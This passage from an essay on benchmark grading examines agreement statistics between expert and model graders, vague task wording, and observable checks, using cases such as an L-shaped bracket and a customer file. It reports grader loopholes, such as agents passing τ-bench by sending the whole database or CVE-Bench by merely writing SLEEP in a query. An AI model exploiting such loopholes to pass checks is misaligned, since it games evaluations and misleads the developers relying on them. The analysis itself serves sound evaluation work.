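Many papers describe their kappa values in words, usually those of a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, which calls 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch themselves described the divisions as arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a university teaching page, also gives a scale by Altman, which calls 0.61–0.80 "good" and merges the lowest grades into "poor". Krippendorff's rule is stricter. Artstein and Poesio report that he originally allowed only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80, and later described even 0.80 as a pretty low standard.

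*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its model grader and human annotators and calls this agreement substantial. A value of 0.71 supports only tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's scale. Artstein and Poesio describe deciding what level of agreement is adequate as "little more than a black art" after reviewing a decade of such figures.

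The Landis and Koch labels work even less well for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values and that the labels don't apply to them. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, where the labels are applied anyway, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757). The two *WorkWorlds* reviewers would be in "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

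How much agreement is enough depends on how the verdicts will be used. A developer who wants to detect a 20-point improvement can tolerate more disagreement than one who wants to rank two agents three points apart. Comparing the number of disputed verdicts with the score difference the benchmark has to detect would justify a level of agreement better than a label such as "substantial".

### Which graders are being compared

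A benchmark paper may report agreement between two experts, between an expert and the grader, or between two model graders. Only agreement between experts tests the expert-agreement standard directly. Agreement between an expert and the grader shows whether the grader applies the criterion as that expert does, but a second expert might apply it differently. Two model graders can agree because the criterion is clear or because they share a mistake, as the three models in DMAIC-Bench sometimes did.

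*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of how varied language models' outputs are, reports agreement among people, between a model and people, and between two models. Three of its authors rated 100 generated texts for validity and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.759. A small Qwen model matched human labels on 80.9% of texts, and GPT-5.4 matched the Qwen model on 73.4%. The study concludes that its grading approximates human judgement. But alpha corrects for chance agreement, unlike the two percentages, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the Qwen model agreed with people more or less than they agreed with one another.

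*Tiny Moves* (2026) has a clearer design for judging whether a text contains errors. Two people labeled the texts using the same prompt as the model, without seeing its labels or each other's. The study calculates alpha for the two people, for each person with the model, for the people's combined verdict with the model, and for all three raters. The last figure is the least useful because it mixes agreement between people with agreement between a person and the model.

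Combining experts' verdicts can also hide disagreement. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both experts flagged it, so a text on which they disagreed is treated as error-free. A model that also finds no error then gets credit for matching a verdict the experts didn't share. A paper can avoid this by reporting the model's results separately for items on which the experts agreed and items on which they disagreed.

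### The human ceiling

Human graders don't agree perfectly with one another, so researchers often treat their level of agreement as a ceiling when assessing how well a model grader agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for instance, calculates a model's kappa with each of three annotators, averages the three values and compares the result with a human baseline of 0.801.

The name "ceiling" is slightly wrong. A grader that contradicts two experts only where they disagree with each other, on a share *d* of outcomes, has an average agreement with them of

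1 − *d*/2

which is halfway between the experts' own agreement and 100%. A grader that only equals the human figure is about as inconsistent as another annotator would be, and there is still room for improvement.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, three pairs of annotators each labelled 30 model responses for a specified kind of violation, and the model grader labelled all 90. The paired annotators agreed on 88.9% of responses (kappa 0.76), and the grader agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the grader is about as consistent with people as they are with each other.

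The annotators agreed on 80 responses and split on ten, while the grader contradicted an annotator in 24 of 180 comparisons. Ten of those contradictions come from the split responses, where any grade contradicts one annotator. The other 14 must come from responses on which the annotators agreed, with two contradictions per response. The grader therefore disagreed with both annotators on seven of those 80 responses, or nearly 9%. These seven are the ones to investigate, and comparing 0.71 with 0.76 does not reveal them.

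Some studies only check that the grader falls within the range of the human pairs. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts to test three model graders:

| What was graded | Model grader with the experts' combined label | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (weighted kappa) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

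All three graders fall within the range of agreement between pairs of experts, but the validity grader only matches the pair that agreed least. This comparison somewhat favours the graders, because they are measured against the combined labels of five experts. Combining labels tends to cancel individual mistakes, whereas both experts' mistakes affect the agreement within a pair. The study also makes the fairer comparison between the graders and individual experts, where agreement ranges from 0.66 to 0.88.

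*Judge's Verdict* adds a test of whether a model could pass for one of the annotators. The test subtracts the average human kappa from the model's kappa and divides by the standard deviation of the human values. In one of its examples, a model with a kappa of 0.79 and a score of −0.8 passes. Three annotators form only three pairs, which are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The test also gets easier to pass as the annotators become less consistent, because the standard deviation grows.

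Low agreement among human experts shouldn't excuse a poor grader. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which has agents explain the inner workings of neural networks, human and model graders agreed well on whether the agent's final description was right. They agreed less on whether its plan for validating the explanation was sound (kappa 0.48), and the human annotators also agreed less with each other on this. The paper recommends using the plan score for qualitative analysis rather than as a headline result. That seems right, because agreement with experts who disagree among themselves doesn't show that a grader is correct.

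At the other extreme, nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Their disagreements are too small to explain a large gap between them and a model grader. The study's agreement figure of 0.996 is for the average of all nine annotators, which is steadier than any one of them. Correlation is also a weaker test than agreement, since a grader that always scored two points lower than the annotators would correlate with them perfectly but could fail work they passed.

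### How many items, and which ones

An agreement figure from a small sample should be reported with an uncertainty interval. The 95% interval for the *WorkWorlds* reviewers' kappa runs from −0.05 to 0.42, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a moderate amount. Showing that kappa is above zero would establish little anyway, as Cohen noted. It is more useful to estimate how far kappa might be below perfect agreement.

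Standard formulas can make the confidence interval too narrow. In Gwet's simulations with 20 items, about 95% of them in one category, the usual formula gave a standard error for kappa that was less than half the true value. The problem had nearly disappeared by 100 items. Gwet warns in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that a widely used formula for Fleiss' kappa, built into packages such as SPSS, is invalid for confidence intervals. Most intervals also account for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of raters, as Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*. An interval for two reviewers is therefore a poor guide to what two others would have done.

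Outcomes from the same task cause a further problem. If two experts read "duplicate" differently in the customer-file task, they may disagree on every agent's version of the file, and 20 such disagreements are really one. A standard correction shows how much this can matter. When each task contributes *m* verdicts and the disagreements within a task have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent verdicts is the total divided by

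1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The 72 criteria in *WorkWorlds* come from eight tasks, nine per task on average. If ρ were 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 28 independent criteria.

One remedy is to resample whole tasks. The analyst draws tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the verdicts from each task drawn, and recalculates kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the 95% confidence interval. *WorkWorlds* uses the same method, with 10,000 resamples, for its agents' pass rates, and cautions that with only eight tasks the true coverage may differ from 95%.

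The agreement rate also depends on how trials are sampled. Suppose a program and a model grader agree on 90% of trials. Two experts agree with each other on 95% of those trials and 60% of the rest, so they agree on 91.5% overall. If half the sample comes from trials on which the automated graders disagreed, the experts' agreement drops to 77.5%, even though the experts and tasks are the same. An overall rate therefore needs to be weighted to match the ordinary mix of trials, as in *Back to Basics*. Kappa needs the same weighting, because disputed trials usually have a different balance of passes and fails.

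Rare verdicts, however, require a larger sample. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. At the rates at which the *WorkWorlds* reviewers chose "not enough", five chance agreements on that verdict would take 1,728 criteria. It would take far less work to deliberately remove the evidence for a few dozen criteria and see whether both reviewers notice, as long as the paper reports that test separately.

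### What a benchmark paper should report

The most useful item is the table of counts, because readers can calculate every coefficient from it and see which way the disagreements go. In *WorkWorlds*, the model grader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the agents under test. Experts agreed with 96.3% of its verdicts on its own work, compared with 93.8% for Grok 4.6's work and 91.3% for Claude Opus 5's. *WorkWorlds* reports no sign of favouritism. But an agreement rate doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails, so it can't show whether the grader's few errors on its own work were wrong passes. A table of counts for each agent would show how many errors of each kind the grader made.

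A paper should report raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure beside the table, along with the coefficient's name, its interval and how the items were chosen. If one verdict is rare, the paper should also report agreement on that verdict alone. The two *WorkWorlds* reviewers gave the verdict "not enough" eight times in total but agreed on it for only one item, so two of the eight verdicts match and agreement is 25%. That is easier to interpret than the choice between 0.21 and 0.91.

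The disagreements should also be listed by task, because kappa would be 0.21 whether six disagreements were spread over six tasks or all fell in one. In the first case, they look like individual slips, which better instructions or more careful reviewers might prevent. In the second, the task itself is the likely cause.

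## How vague criteria split expert verdicts

A vaguely worded task splits expert verdicts through a series of choices that people and the agent make separately:

1. The task's author writes an instruction that a competent reader can take in more than one way.
2. The agent settles on one reading, often without mentioning it, and does the work accordingly.
3. Each expert settles on a reading and judges the outcome by it.
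4. The grader's author builds one reading into the program, the reference answer or the rubric.

Nobody has to make a mistake at any of these steps. If everyone happens to choose the same reading, the vagueness goes unnoticed.

### Three readings of the customer file

In the invented customer-file task, "Remove the duplicate customers" has at least three reasonable readings. Removing identical rows deletes the second Ana Ruiz and leaves seven rows. Removing rows whose email addresses match exactly also deletes one of Ben Okafor's rows and leaves six. Ignoring letter case in the match also deletes one of Chloe Martin's rows and leaves five.

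An expert could defend any of these. Deleting one of Ben's rows loses a phone number that may still work, but two rows with the same email address probably describe the same person. In Chloe's case, the email standard lets mail servers treat capital and small letters before the @ sign as different, though hardly any do.

Suppose Expert A counts identical rows as duplicates, Expert B counts exact email matches, and the grader's author decided to ignore letter case.

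| Agent's output | Expert A | Expert B | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 rows (identical rows removed) | pass | fail | fail |
| 6 rows (exact email matches removed) | fail | pass | fail |
| 5 rows (email matches removed, ignoring case) | fail | fail | pass |

The experts disagree on the first two outputs and agree on the third, where the grader's verdict differs from theirs. A benchmark maker who showed them only the five-row file would see the experts agree and find what looks like a bug in the grader. If the benchmark maker then changed the grader to match one expert, the other would disagree with it.

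An agent's score also depends on which reading the grader's author adopted. Suppose an agent cleans the file without error under whichever reading it chooses, and produces the seven-row file in 50% of trials, the six-row file in 30% and the five-row file in 20%. It would score 50%, 30% or 20%, depending on which file the grader accepts, and Experts A and B would disagree on 80% of its trials.

Defining "duplicate" may not be enough to make experts agree, either. Two experts who both define duplicates as exact email matches can still disagree about which of Ben's phone numbers the file should keep.

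### What task authors leave out

The gaps in published benchmarks are often simpler than an ambiguous word. A common one is a location or name that the test requires but the instruction omits. Anthropic's example of a script with no stated file path came from Terminal-Bench, but Anthropic doesn't identify the task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar fault in the Terminal-Bench task install-windows-3.11.

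In that task, the agent has to run an old version of Windows inside QEMU, a program that imitates a complete computer, and provide a way to send it keystrokes from outside. The instruction doesn't specify a protocol, connection type or path, but the test tries only a socket (a file through which programs exchange data) at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock. An agent whose setup accepted keystrokes only over a network connection would fail.

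A threshold can cause the same problem. In some METR tasks, agents were told to reach a score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic reports that this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better.

That would make the fault especially damaging to comparisons between models, because it would favor one model's habits over another's. However, Anthropic makes Claude, and its account is second-hand. It mentions "several" tasks without naming them or giving the effect on any model's score.

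Some criteria omit conventions that their author took for granted. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, and its grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% and reached 95% after Anthropic fixed several problems and ran the model in less restrictive software. The rounding rule was only one of those problems, so its effect on the score is unknown.

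A Terminal-Bench task that asks for a program valid in both C and Python had a similar unwritten rule. According to Wang and colleagues, its test required the folder to contain only the source file. An agent that compiled its program to check it and left the compiled copy in the folder could fail even though the program worked.

The clearest faults are contradictions between the instructions and the tests. The release note for version 2.1 from Terminal-Bench (2026) describes a task, query-optimize, whose instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query while the tests expected Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect. In another task, agents had to strip JavaScript from web pages without reformatting them, but Wang and colleagues report that the tests relied on a library that reformats pages. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that mismatches between instructions and tests were the most common fault,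 affecting 57% of the 28 tasks that the Terminal-Bench team repaired for version 2.1.

Two experts who saw only the instruction and the finished work would probably agree in most of these cases. They would pass the working keyboard connection and the PostgreSQL query, but the grader would fail both. Experts tend to agree with each other and disagree with the grader when a requirement exists only in the test, whereas words with two ordinary meanings, such as "duplicate", lead the experts to different verdicts.

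### A bracket with two possible depths

In most benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the wording, a faulty check or a careless expert. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) largely rules out a faulty check, because its grader measures physical dimensions exactly. The paper tests whether agents can design mechanical parts from written specifications. The agent writes code for a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which builds a solid model of the part, and the grader measures the model's size, holes, volume and centre of mass.

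The benchmark has 13 tasks with a total of 122 checks, each with a published tolerance. Every task has a reference solution that had to pass all its checks before any agent's work was graded. Four language models attempted each task three times in each of three set-ups. They wrote the code in one go, revised it after receiving measurements of the part, or worked as a planner, a coder and a checker. Of the 468 attempts, 373 produced a valid solid.

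A practising mechanical engineer then judged 81 of the valid parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The engineer was a co-author but had written neither the specifications nor the grader. The sample included all 56 valid parts that the grader had failed and 25 chosen at random from those it had passed. The published breakdown of the disagreements is enough to reconstruct the full table of verdicts:

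| | Engineer: pass | Engineer: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Grader: fail | 13 | 43 | 56 |
| Total | 37 | 44 | 81 |

The engineer and the grader agreed on 67 of the 81 parts (82.7%), with a kappa of 0.64. Ten of their 14 disagreements came from a single task, an L-shaped bracket, which accounted for 19 of the parts. If the disagreements had been scattered at random, about three would have involved the bracket.

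The specification described a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep overall if the wall stands on the base, and 48 mm deep if the wall is attached outside it. The grader required 40 mm, but the engineer read the specification as meaning 48 mm.

Measurement error can't explain a gap of 8 mm. When Rodrigues and colleagues halved every tolerance and regraded all the attempts, no verdict changed. The agents' behaviour also suggests that the wording was the cause. In the set-up where agents saw measurements before declaring a part finished, the grader still failed five parts that they had declared finished, three of them brackets. An agent that believes the depth should be 48 mm has no reason to change it when an accurate measurement shows 48 mm.

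A single interpretation can also cause an agent to fail several checks. One of those three brackets failed on depth, volume and centre of mass, probably all because of where the agent had put the wall. Counting these failures separately would make the agent look careless, even though it may have made only one debatable choice.

Without the bracket, raw agreement rises to 93.5% and kappa to 0.87. The study's main result is the rate of "silent failures", in which an agent declares a valid part finished but the grader fails it. The bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures, and the engineer would have passed nine of those 13.

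| Set-up | Silent failures, all tasks | Without the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Code written in one go | 22 of 156 (14.1%) | 16 of 144 (11.1%) |
| Measurements before finishing | 5 of 156 (3.2%) | 2 of 144 (1.4%) |
| Planner, coder and checker | 4 of 156 (2.6%) | 0 of 144 |

The set-ups rank in the same order either way, so the vague task mainly inflated the absolute rates. This would mislead readers who want to know how often an agent delivers a wrong part more than readers who are comparing set-ups.

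In the other four disagreements, the grader failed a part that the engineer passed. Rodrigues and colleagues treat these as possible grader errors, but the engineer worked from images of the parts and may have missed a fault that the program measured. A single expert's verdict isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The study also doesn't test the two-expert standard directly, because it used only one expert. It compares one engineer with a program that applies the specification writers' interpretation. Rodrigues and colleagues say a second, external rater would strengthen the review.

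The agreement figures also depend on how the parts were chosen, because the sample deliberately included many failed parts. If the 25 passes in the sample are representative of all 317 parts that the grader passed, agreement over the ordinary mix of valid parts would be about 93%. That estimate is rough because the engineer rejected one of the 25 passes, and that single rejection counts as nearly 13 parts in the calculation.

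The kappa of 0.87 should also be read with caution, since removing the task with the most disagreement is bound to raise agreement. Rodrigues and colleagues set a target of at least 0.8 in advance and report missing it. With only 13 tasks, the study can't show how often specifications go wrong in this way. A stronger test would be to reword the bracket task and have new engineers judge new parts.

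### Details that only the engineers' patch contained

The review of Meta's coding benchmarks covers tasks whose instructions were not written for grading. The agent receives the title and summary of a change that Meta's engineers had already made. Titles and summaries are meant for colleagues who can open the change itself, so they can leave out details that the agent needs.

Shahidi and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random, six from each of the five benchmarks, and ran a newer and an older model on each task. Two of the 60 runs produced nothing to grade. The experts rated the verdict correct for 69% of the other 58 runs, with a 95% interval from 53% to 83%.

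Details missing from the task descriptions caused all five wrong verdicts, which were all fails, and most of the 13 arguable ones. The experts also rated the 30 tasks and judged six to be poor. Four were unclear or underspecified, and two specified too much.

The review had only one rater per task, so it can't measure agreement between experts. But an "arguable" rating may be the closest a single expert can come to predicting a split, and 22% of the verdicts received one. The true share could be higher, because the experts read the grader's reasoning before rating the verdicts.

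In both studies, most of the wrong verdicts on vague tasks were fails that should have been passes. This is expected when a grader accepts only one of several reasonable readings of a task, because an agent that chooses another reading fails. The CAD sample contained more fails than passes, but the engineer also overturned a larger share of the fails (13 of 56, or 23%) than of the passes (one of 25, or 4%).

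The system that builds Meta's benchmarks can miss these gaps. One of its main quality checks is whether stronger models pass more tasks than weaker ones. Shahidi and colleagues note that an underspecified task can lower all models' pass rates alike without changing their ranking. They propose filtering out or rewriting such tasks in future work.

### Telling a gap from a fair inference

No instruction can mention everything, so a competent agent has to fill in what a reasonable client would expect. For example, an agent asked to clean a customer file should keep the column headings even if the instructions don't mention them. If a benchmark maker treats every omission as a defect, the instructions will end up closely resembling a list of what the test checks.

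Wang and colleagues give the AI agent that audits benchmarks a rule for deciding whether a task is at fault. The agent being tested must be able to find everything it needs in the instruction, the files provided or standard knowledge of the field. To apply the rule, the auditor predicts how five competent developers would do with the instruction if they couldn't see the tests. If most of the developers' work would fail the tests, the task is at fault.

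The auditor then grades the fault:

- **0, no fault.** The instruction is sufficient. This includes tasks that are clear but very hard, and vague tasks for which the field has a standard approach.
- **1, minor.** A competent developer can work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort, and some will choose another reasonable reading.
- **2, major.** The instruction omits or obscures something that no amount of expertise could supply.

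A low pass rate alone doesn't show whether a task is difficult or vague. The agent is at fault if it misreads a clear requirement or doesn't know a standard technique, but the task is at fault if its tests require a function name that the instruction never gives, even if the agent's work has other flaws.

The five developers are imaginary, however. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, predicts what they would do after it has read the tests and usually the reference solution. Knowing the expected answer can make an interpretation seem more obvious than it is. The model's instructions partly guard against this by requiring it to report a gap even when the reference solution makes the intended interpretation obvious.

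The rule's majority standard can also conflict with another standard in the same instructions, which faults a task if two competent developers could reasonably disagree about what it asks and the tests accept only one interpretation. Suppose 30% of competent developers choose a reading that the tests reject. In a random group of five, a majority would fail only 16% of the time, so the majority standard would usually not fault the task. Yet two developers chosen at random would read it differently 42% of the time. The minor grade seems intended for such tasks, but an auditor who relied only on the majority standard would miss many of them.

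The L-bracket is a good test of the rule because both sides have reasonable arguments. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that engineers normally measure each leg of an angle bracket from the outer corner to the tip, so the 40 mm depth should include the wall. The specification also called the height of the upright leg an "overall height", which suggests that the depth was an overall figure too. If this argument is accepted, it is fair to infer that the 40 mm includes the wall, and the fault is graded 0.

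But a practising engineer read the same words the other way. The engineer passed nine silent failures out of 36 attempts at the bracket, and the agents in those nine apparently read the words that way too. A convention that a working professional doesn't apply is a weak basis for failing an agent. The minor grade seems right, since the text contains enough clues to work out 40 mm but a competent reader can miss them.

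A second fault in query-optimize is harder to classify. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, the test required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. Some engineers asked to speed up a query would assume they should rewrite only the query. Others would add an index, a lookup structure that speeds up searches, which changes the file without altering any record. The Terminal-Bench team decided that the restriction needed to be in the instructions. The auditor that Wang and colleagues built did not report this fault, either because it treated the restriction as a fair inference or because it missed the restriction.

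In doubtful cases like these, it helps to ask whether the missing sentence would give away part of the answer. Writing "40 mm overall depth" wouldn't make the bracket any easier to model, and "do not change the database" rules out one approach without revealing how to write a faster query, so both belong in the instruction. But telling an agent in DMAIC-Bench, the benchmark of industrial quality control, to stop if an instrument distinguishes fewer than five categories would give it the knowledge the task is meant to test. Leaving the rule out is fair as long as a published standard supports it.

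By this test, the customer file has a gap. Many data tools compare whole rows by default, so an expert could call the seven-row answer standard. But whether two rows with different phone numbers represent one customer depends on how the business keeps its records, which an expert in data cleaning can't know without being told. The author could define a duplicate in the instruction, put the definition in a file the agent can find, or pass the agent only if it asks for the definition.

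## Observable checks

Once the task writer has defined "duplicate" for the customer-file task, a program can test whether any duplicates remain. This test is an observable check because its result depends on the outcome and not on who grades it. The task writer still has to interpret the request, but does so once, in writing, instead of leaving it to each grader.

### From a requirement to a check

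| Kind of fact | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | Save a list of overdue invoices | The file exists and contains exactly those invoices |
| Database state | Refund the customer, up to $100 | A processed refund of $100 or less exists |
| Program behaviour | Fix the bug without breaking anything | Tests that failed now pass, and tests that passed still do |
| Number | Report the part's mass to within 1% | The answer is within 1% of the known mass |
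| Required fields | Log an incident with a priority and an owner | Both fields in the new record have the requested values |

A check should test a fact as close as possible to what the client wants. When an agent places an order on one of WebArena's websites, the grader checks the site's records for the order. Anthropic points out that a confirmation page alone doesn't prove the order exists.

A check on a numeric answer needs a tolerance wider than the differences between correct methods and narrower than the smallest error that matters. Suppose rounding at different stages can change a correct invoice total by two cents, while forgetting the delivery charge changes it by four dollars. Any tolerance between those amounts will accept the rounding differences and catch the missing charge. If correct methods can differ by as much as an error that matters, no tolerance will work, and the task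 instructions have to specify how to round.

Every requirement in the instruction also needs a check, and every check has to rest on something the instruction says. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, say a checker should test "exactly what the task statement declares". If a requirement has no check, an agent can ignore it and still pass. Checks for unstated requirements can wrongly fail an agent that followed the instruction, as when Terminal-Bench tests looked for a script in a location that the instruction never gave.

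Under Anthropic's rule, everything the grader checks should be clear from the task. The grader should also check everything the task requires, which the rule doesn't cover. An agent that does nothing passes many of τ-bench's airline tasks because no check covers the required refusal.

A task author can apply the two-way rule by listing the requirements in one column and the checks in another, then linking each requirement to the checks that test it. A file in the environment or a published standard can also support a check. Any requirement or check left without a link or other support is a fault in the instruction or the grader.

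### The customer file, rewritten

Here is a version of the instruction that leaves much less to interpretation:

> The file /work/customers.csv has the columns name, email and phone. Two rows belong to the same customer if their email addresses match when you ignore letter case. For each customer, keep only the row that comes first in the file, and do not change its values. Save the result as /work/customers_clean.csv with the same three columns. Do not change customers.csv.

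It now specifies the matching key (the email address), the record to keep and the output path. Each requirement has a check:

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Save the result at the stated path | A readable CSV file exists at /work/customers_clean.csv |
| Use the same three columns | The columns are name, email and phone, with no others |
| Keep only one row per customer | No email address occurs twice after conversion to lower case |
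| Keep a row for every customer | All five addresses from the original file are present |
| Keep the first row and its values | Each row equals the first original row with that address |
| Leave the original alone | customers.csv matches a copy made before the trial |

The seven-row and six-row files from the earlier example now fail the third check, whichever expert looks at them. A five-row file passes if it keeps Ben Okafor's first phone number and the first spelling of Chloe Martin's address.

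A grader that only counted rows would be far too loose, because it would accept all 56 ways of keeping five of the eight rows. Eight of them leave one row per customer, and only two give the required file (two because Ana Ruiz's rows are identical).

The program should read the new file and the stored answer as tables and ignore the order of the rows. A character-by-character comparison would fail an agent that put quotation marks around the names or listed the customers in another order, even though the instruction forbids neither.

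Even after the rewrite, "keep the first row" may be the wrong business rule, since Ben's second number may be newer. The task also no longer tests whether an agent would notice that the original request was ambiguous.

### Checking the checks

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on faults they found in published benchmarks. They grouped its items on outcomes by grading method, and most of these items guard against a specific kind of wrong verdict.

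| Grading method | What the author should ensure | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Match the whole text | Equivalent wordings and extra words are acceptable | "12 May" fails because the stored answer is "May 12" |
| Search for a phrase | Negation counts | "Not eligible" passes because it contains "eligible" |
| | Listing every possible answer doesn't work | An agent that prints the whole database passes |
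| | The answer is hard to guess | A lucky guess passes |
| Extract a final answer | The task states the required format | A correct answer fails because it doesn't start with "Answer:" |
| Compare states | The stored answer covers every state that success can produce | A valid alternative fails |
| | The comparison includes things that shouldn't change | Damage to other records goes unnoticed |
| | The target state is hard to reach by accident | An agent that does nothing passes |
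| Unit tests | People have verified the tests, and measurements show how much of the code they exercise | A faulty repair passes or a sound one fails |
| Tests with generated inputs | Inputs vary in type, size and layout, include edge cases and affect the output | Code that works for one kind of input passes |
| End-to-end tests | Tests cover every branch of the workflow and give repeatable results | A broken branch passes, or identical work gets different verdicts |

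Checks on text answers can pass replies that should fail. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader searches the reply for text copied word for word from the database, so an agent can pass by sending the customer the entire database. Checks can also fail correct answers when a task doesn't state the format it requires. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that unstated formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

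A state can also be a poor sign of success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then infers from any delay whether the guess was right. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

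In KernelBench, agents write small programs for graphics chips, and the grader compares their output with a reference program's on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Varying the inputs also doesn't help if the correct output stays the same. The function ReLU, for instance, returns zero for every negative number, so a test that uses only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero.

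A check that was right when the benchmark appeared can also stop working. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and the grader finds information by its position in the page's code. After the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

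### Whether observable criteria bring agreement

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement among experts, in *MKA*, for a benchmark of professional work. In each of its 200 tasks, agents read material such as blueprints, charts and medical scans, then produce a report, spreadsheet or presentation. The tasks have an average of about 71 criteria, each stating the value, tolerance or property to look for.

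For 50 of these tasks, three domain experts independently graded one agent's work without knowing which model produced it. All three agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. Singh and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the criteria specify objective facts such as computed values and required fields.

However, the experts graded only some of the criteria. Singh and colleagues kept those weighted at least 3 out of 5, about half of the total, and removed redundant checks that high-scoring work had passed. Removing easy passes would, if anything, lower agreement, but keeping only the important criteria may have raised it. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model graders agreed on 74% of the "nice-to-have" criteria and about 81% of the more important ones, though experts might not show the same pattern.

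Experts can also agree on nearly every criterion and still disagree about whole tasks. If they disagreed on a random 0.3% of criteria, they would disagree on at least one criterion in about 19% of tasks with 71 criteria. If work passes only when it meets every criterion, one such disagreement could lead to opposite verdicts.

The larger problem is that MKA has no version with vague criteria for comparison. Its experts may have agreed because the criteria were observable, or because the tasks had clear answers. Separating these explanations requires grading the same outcomes under both vague and observable criteria.

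*LH-Bench* (2026) comes close to this design. Three model graders scored the same 92 attempts to turn a visual design into working web pages, using two sets of rubrics. Their average kappa was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four that experts wrote to give the graders observable boundaries. But the sets differed in author and number of rubrics as well as wording, so the comparison can't show which difference raised agreement. The model graders also barely agreed with a human expert about individual attempts (kappa 0.08 or less).

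In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, replacing three grades with two raised agreement between people and model graders by about 20 percentage points. If grades were assigned at random with equal probability, agreement would rise by about 17 points from the same change, so much of the increase may be due to chance agreement.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a better-controlled test of clearer wording, with hypotheses fixed in advance. A language model rewrote the rubric clauses on which five model graders disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses. For news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was 0.069 higher with the targeted rewrite than with the original rubric, and 0.074 higher than with the control. For medical conversations and general chat, any gains were too small to meet the study's threshold.

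In Han and Kim's study, rewording the criteria did not detectably improve agreement with human ratings on any of the three datasets. But the human raters had used the original wording, so the study can't show whether clearer wording would make experts agree more with one another. It also didn't test observable checks, because its procedure tried to replace each of 75 criteria with one of four simple programs, such as a detector of repeated phrases, and found no match for any criterion.

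Evidence from human raters suggests that splitting a judgement into a checklist isn't enough to make raters agree, since an item such as "argues convincingly" is still open to interpretation. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marking students' written answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 economics criteria and 32 of 72 medical criteria, although they agreed more on overall performance. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* likewise found a checklist to be the least reliable of three ways to grade doctors' emergency skills, although other research on medical simulations has reported better results for checklists.

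What a rubric line refers to seems to matter more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), model graders came closest to human raters where the rubric referred to something visible in the text. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), an analysis of doctors' verdicts on AI medical answers, found that gaps in the information were associated with more than double the odds of disagreement. But those gaps explained only 3.4% of the variation, so most of it would remain even if they were filled.

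The evidence therefore supports using observable criteria but does not show how much they increase agreement. Testing this directly would be fairly simple, and suitable data may already exist. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model graders, using 250 model responses that three experts had scored both on a five-point scale and with yes/no questions. The same scores could show whether the experts agreed more with one another on the yes/no questions.

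### Precise checks that give wrong verdicts

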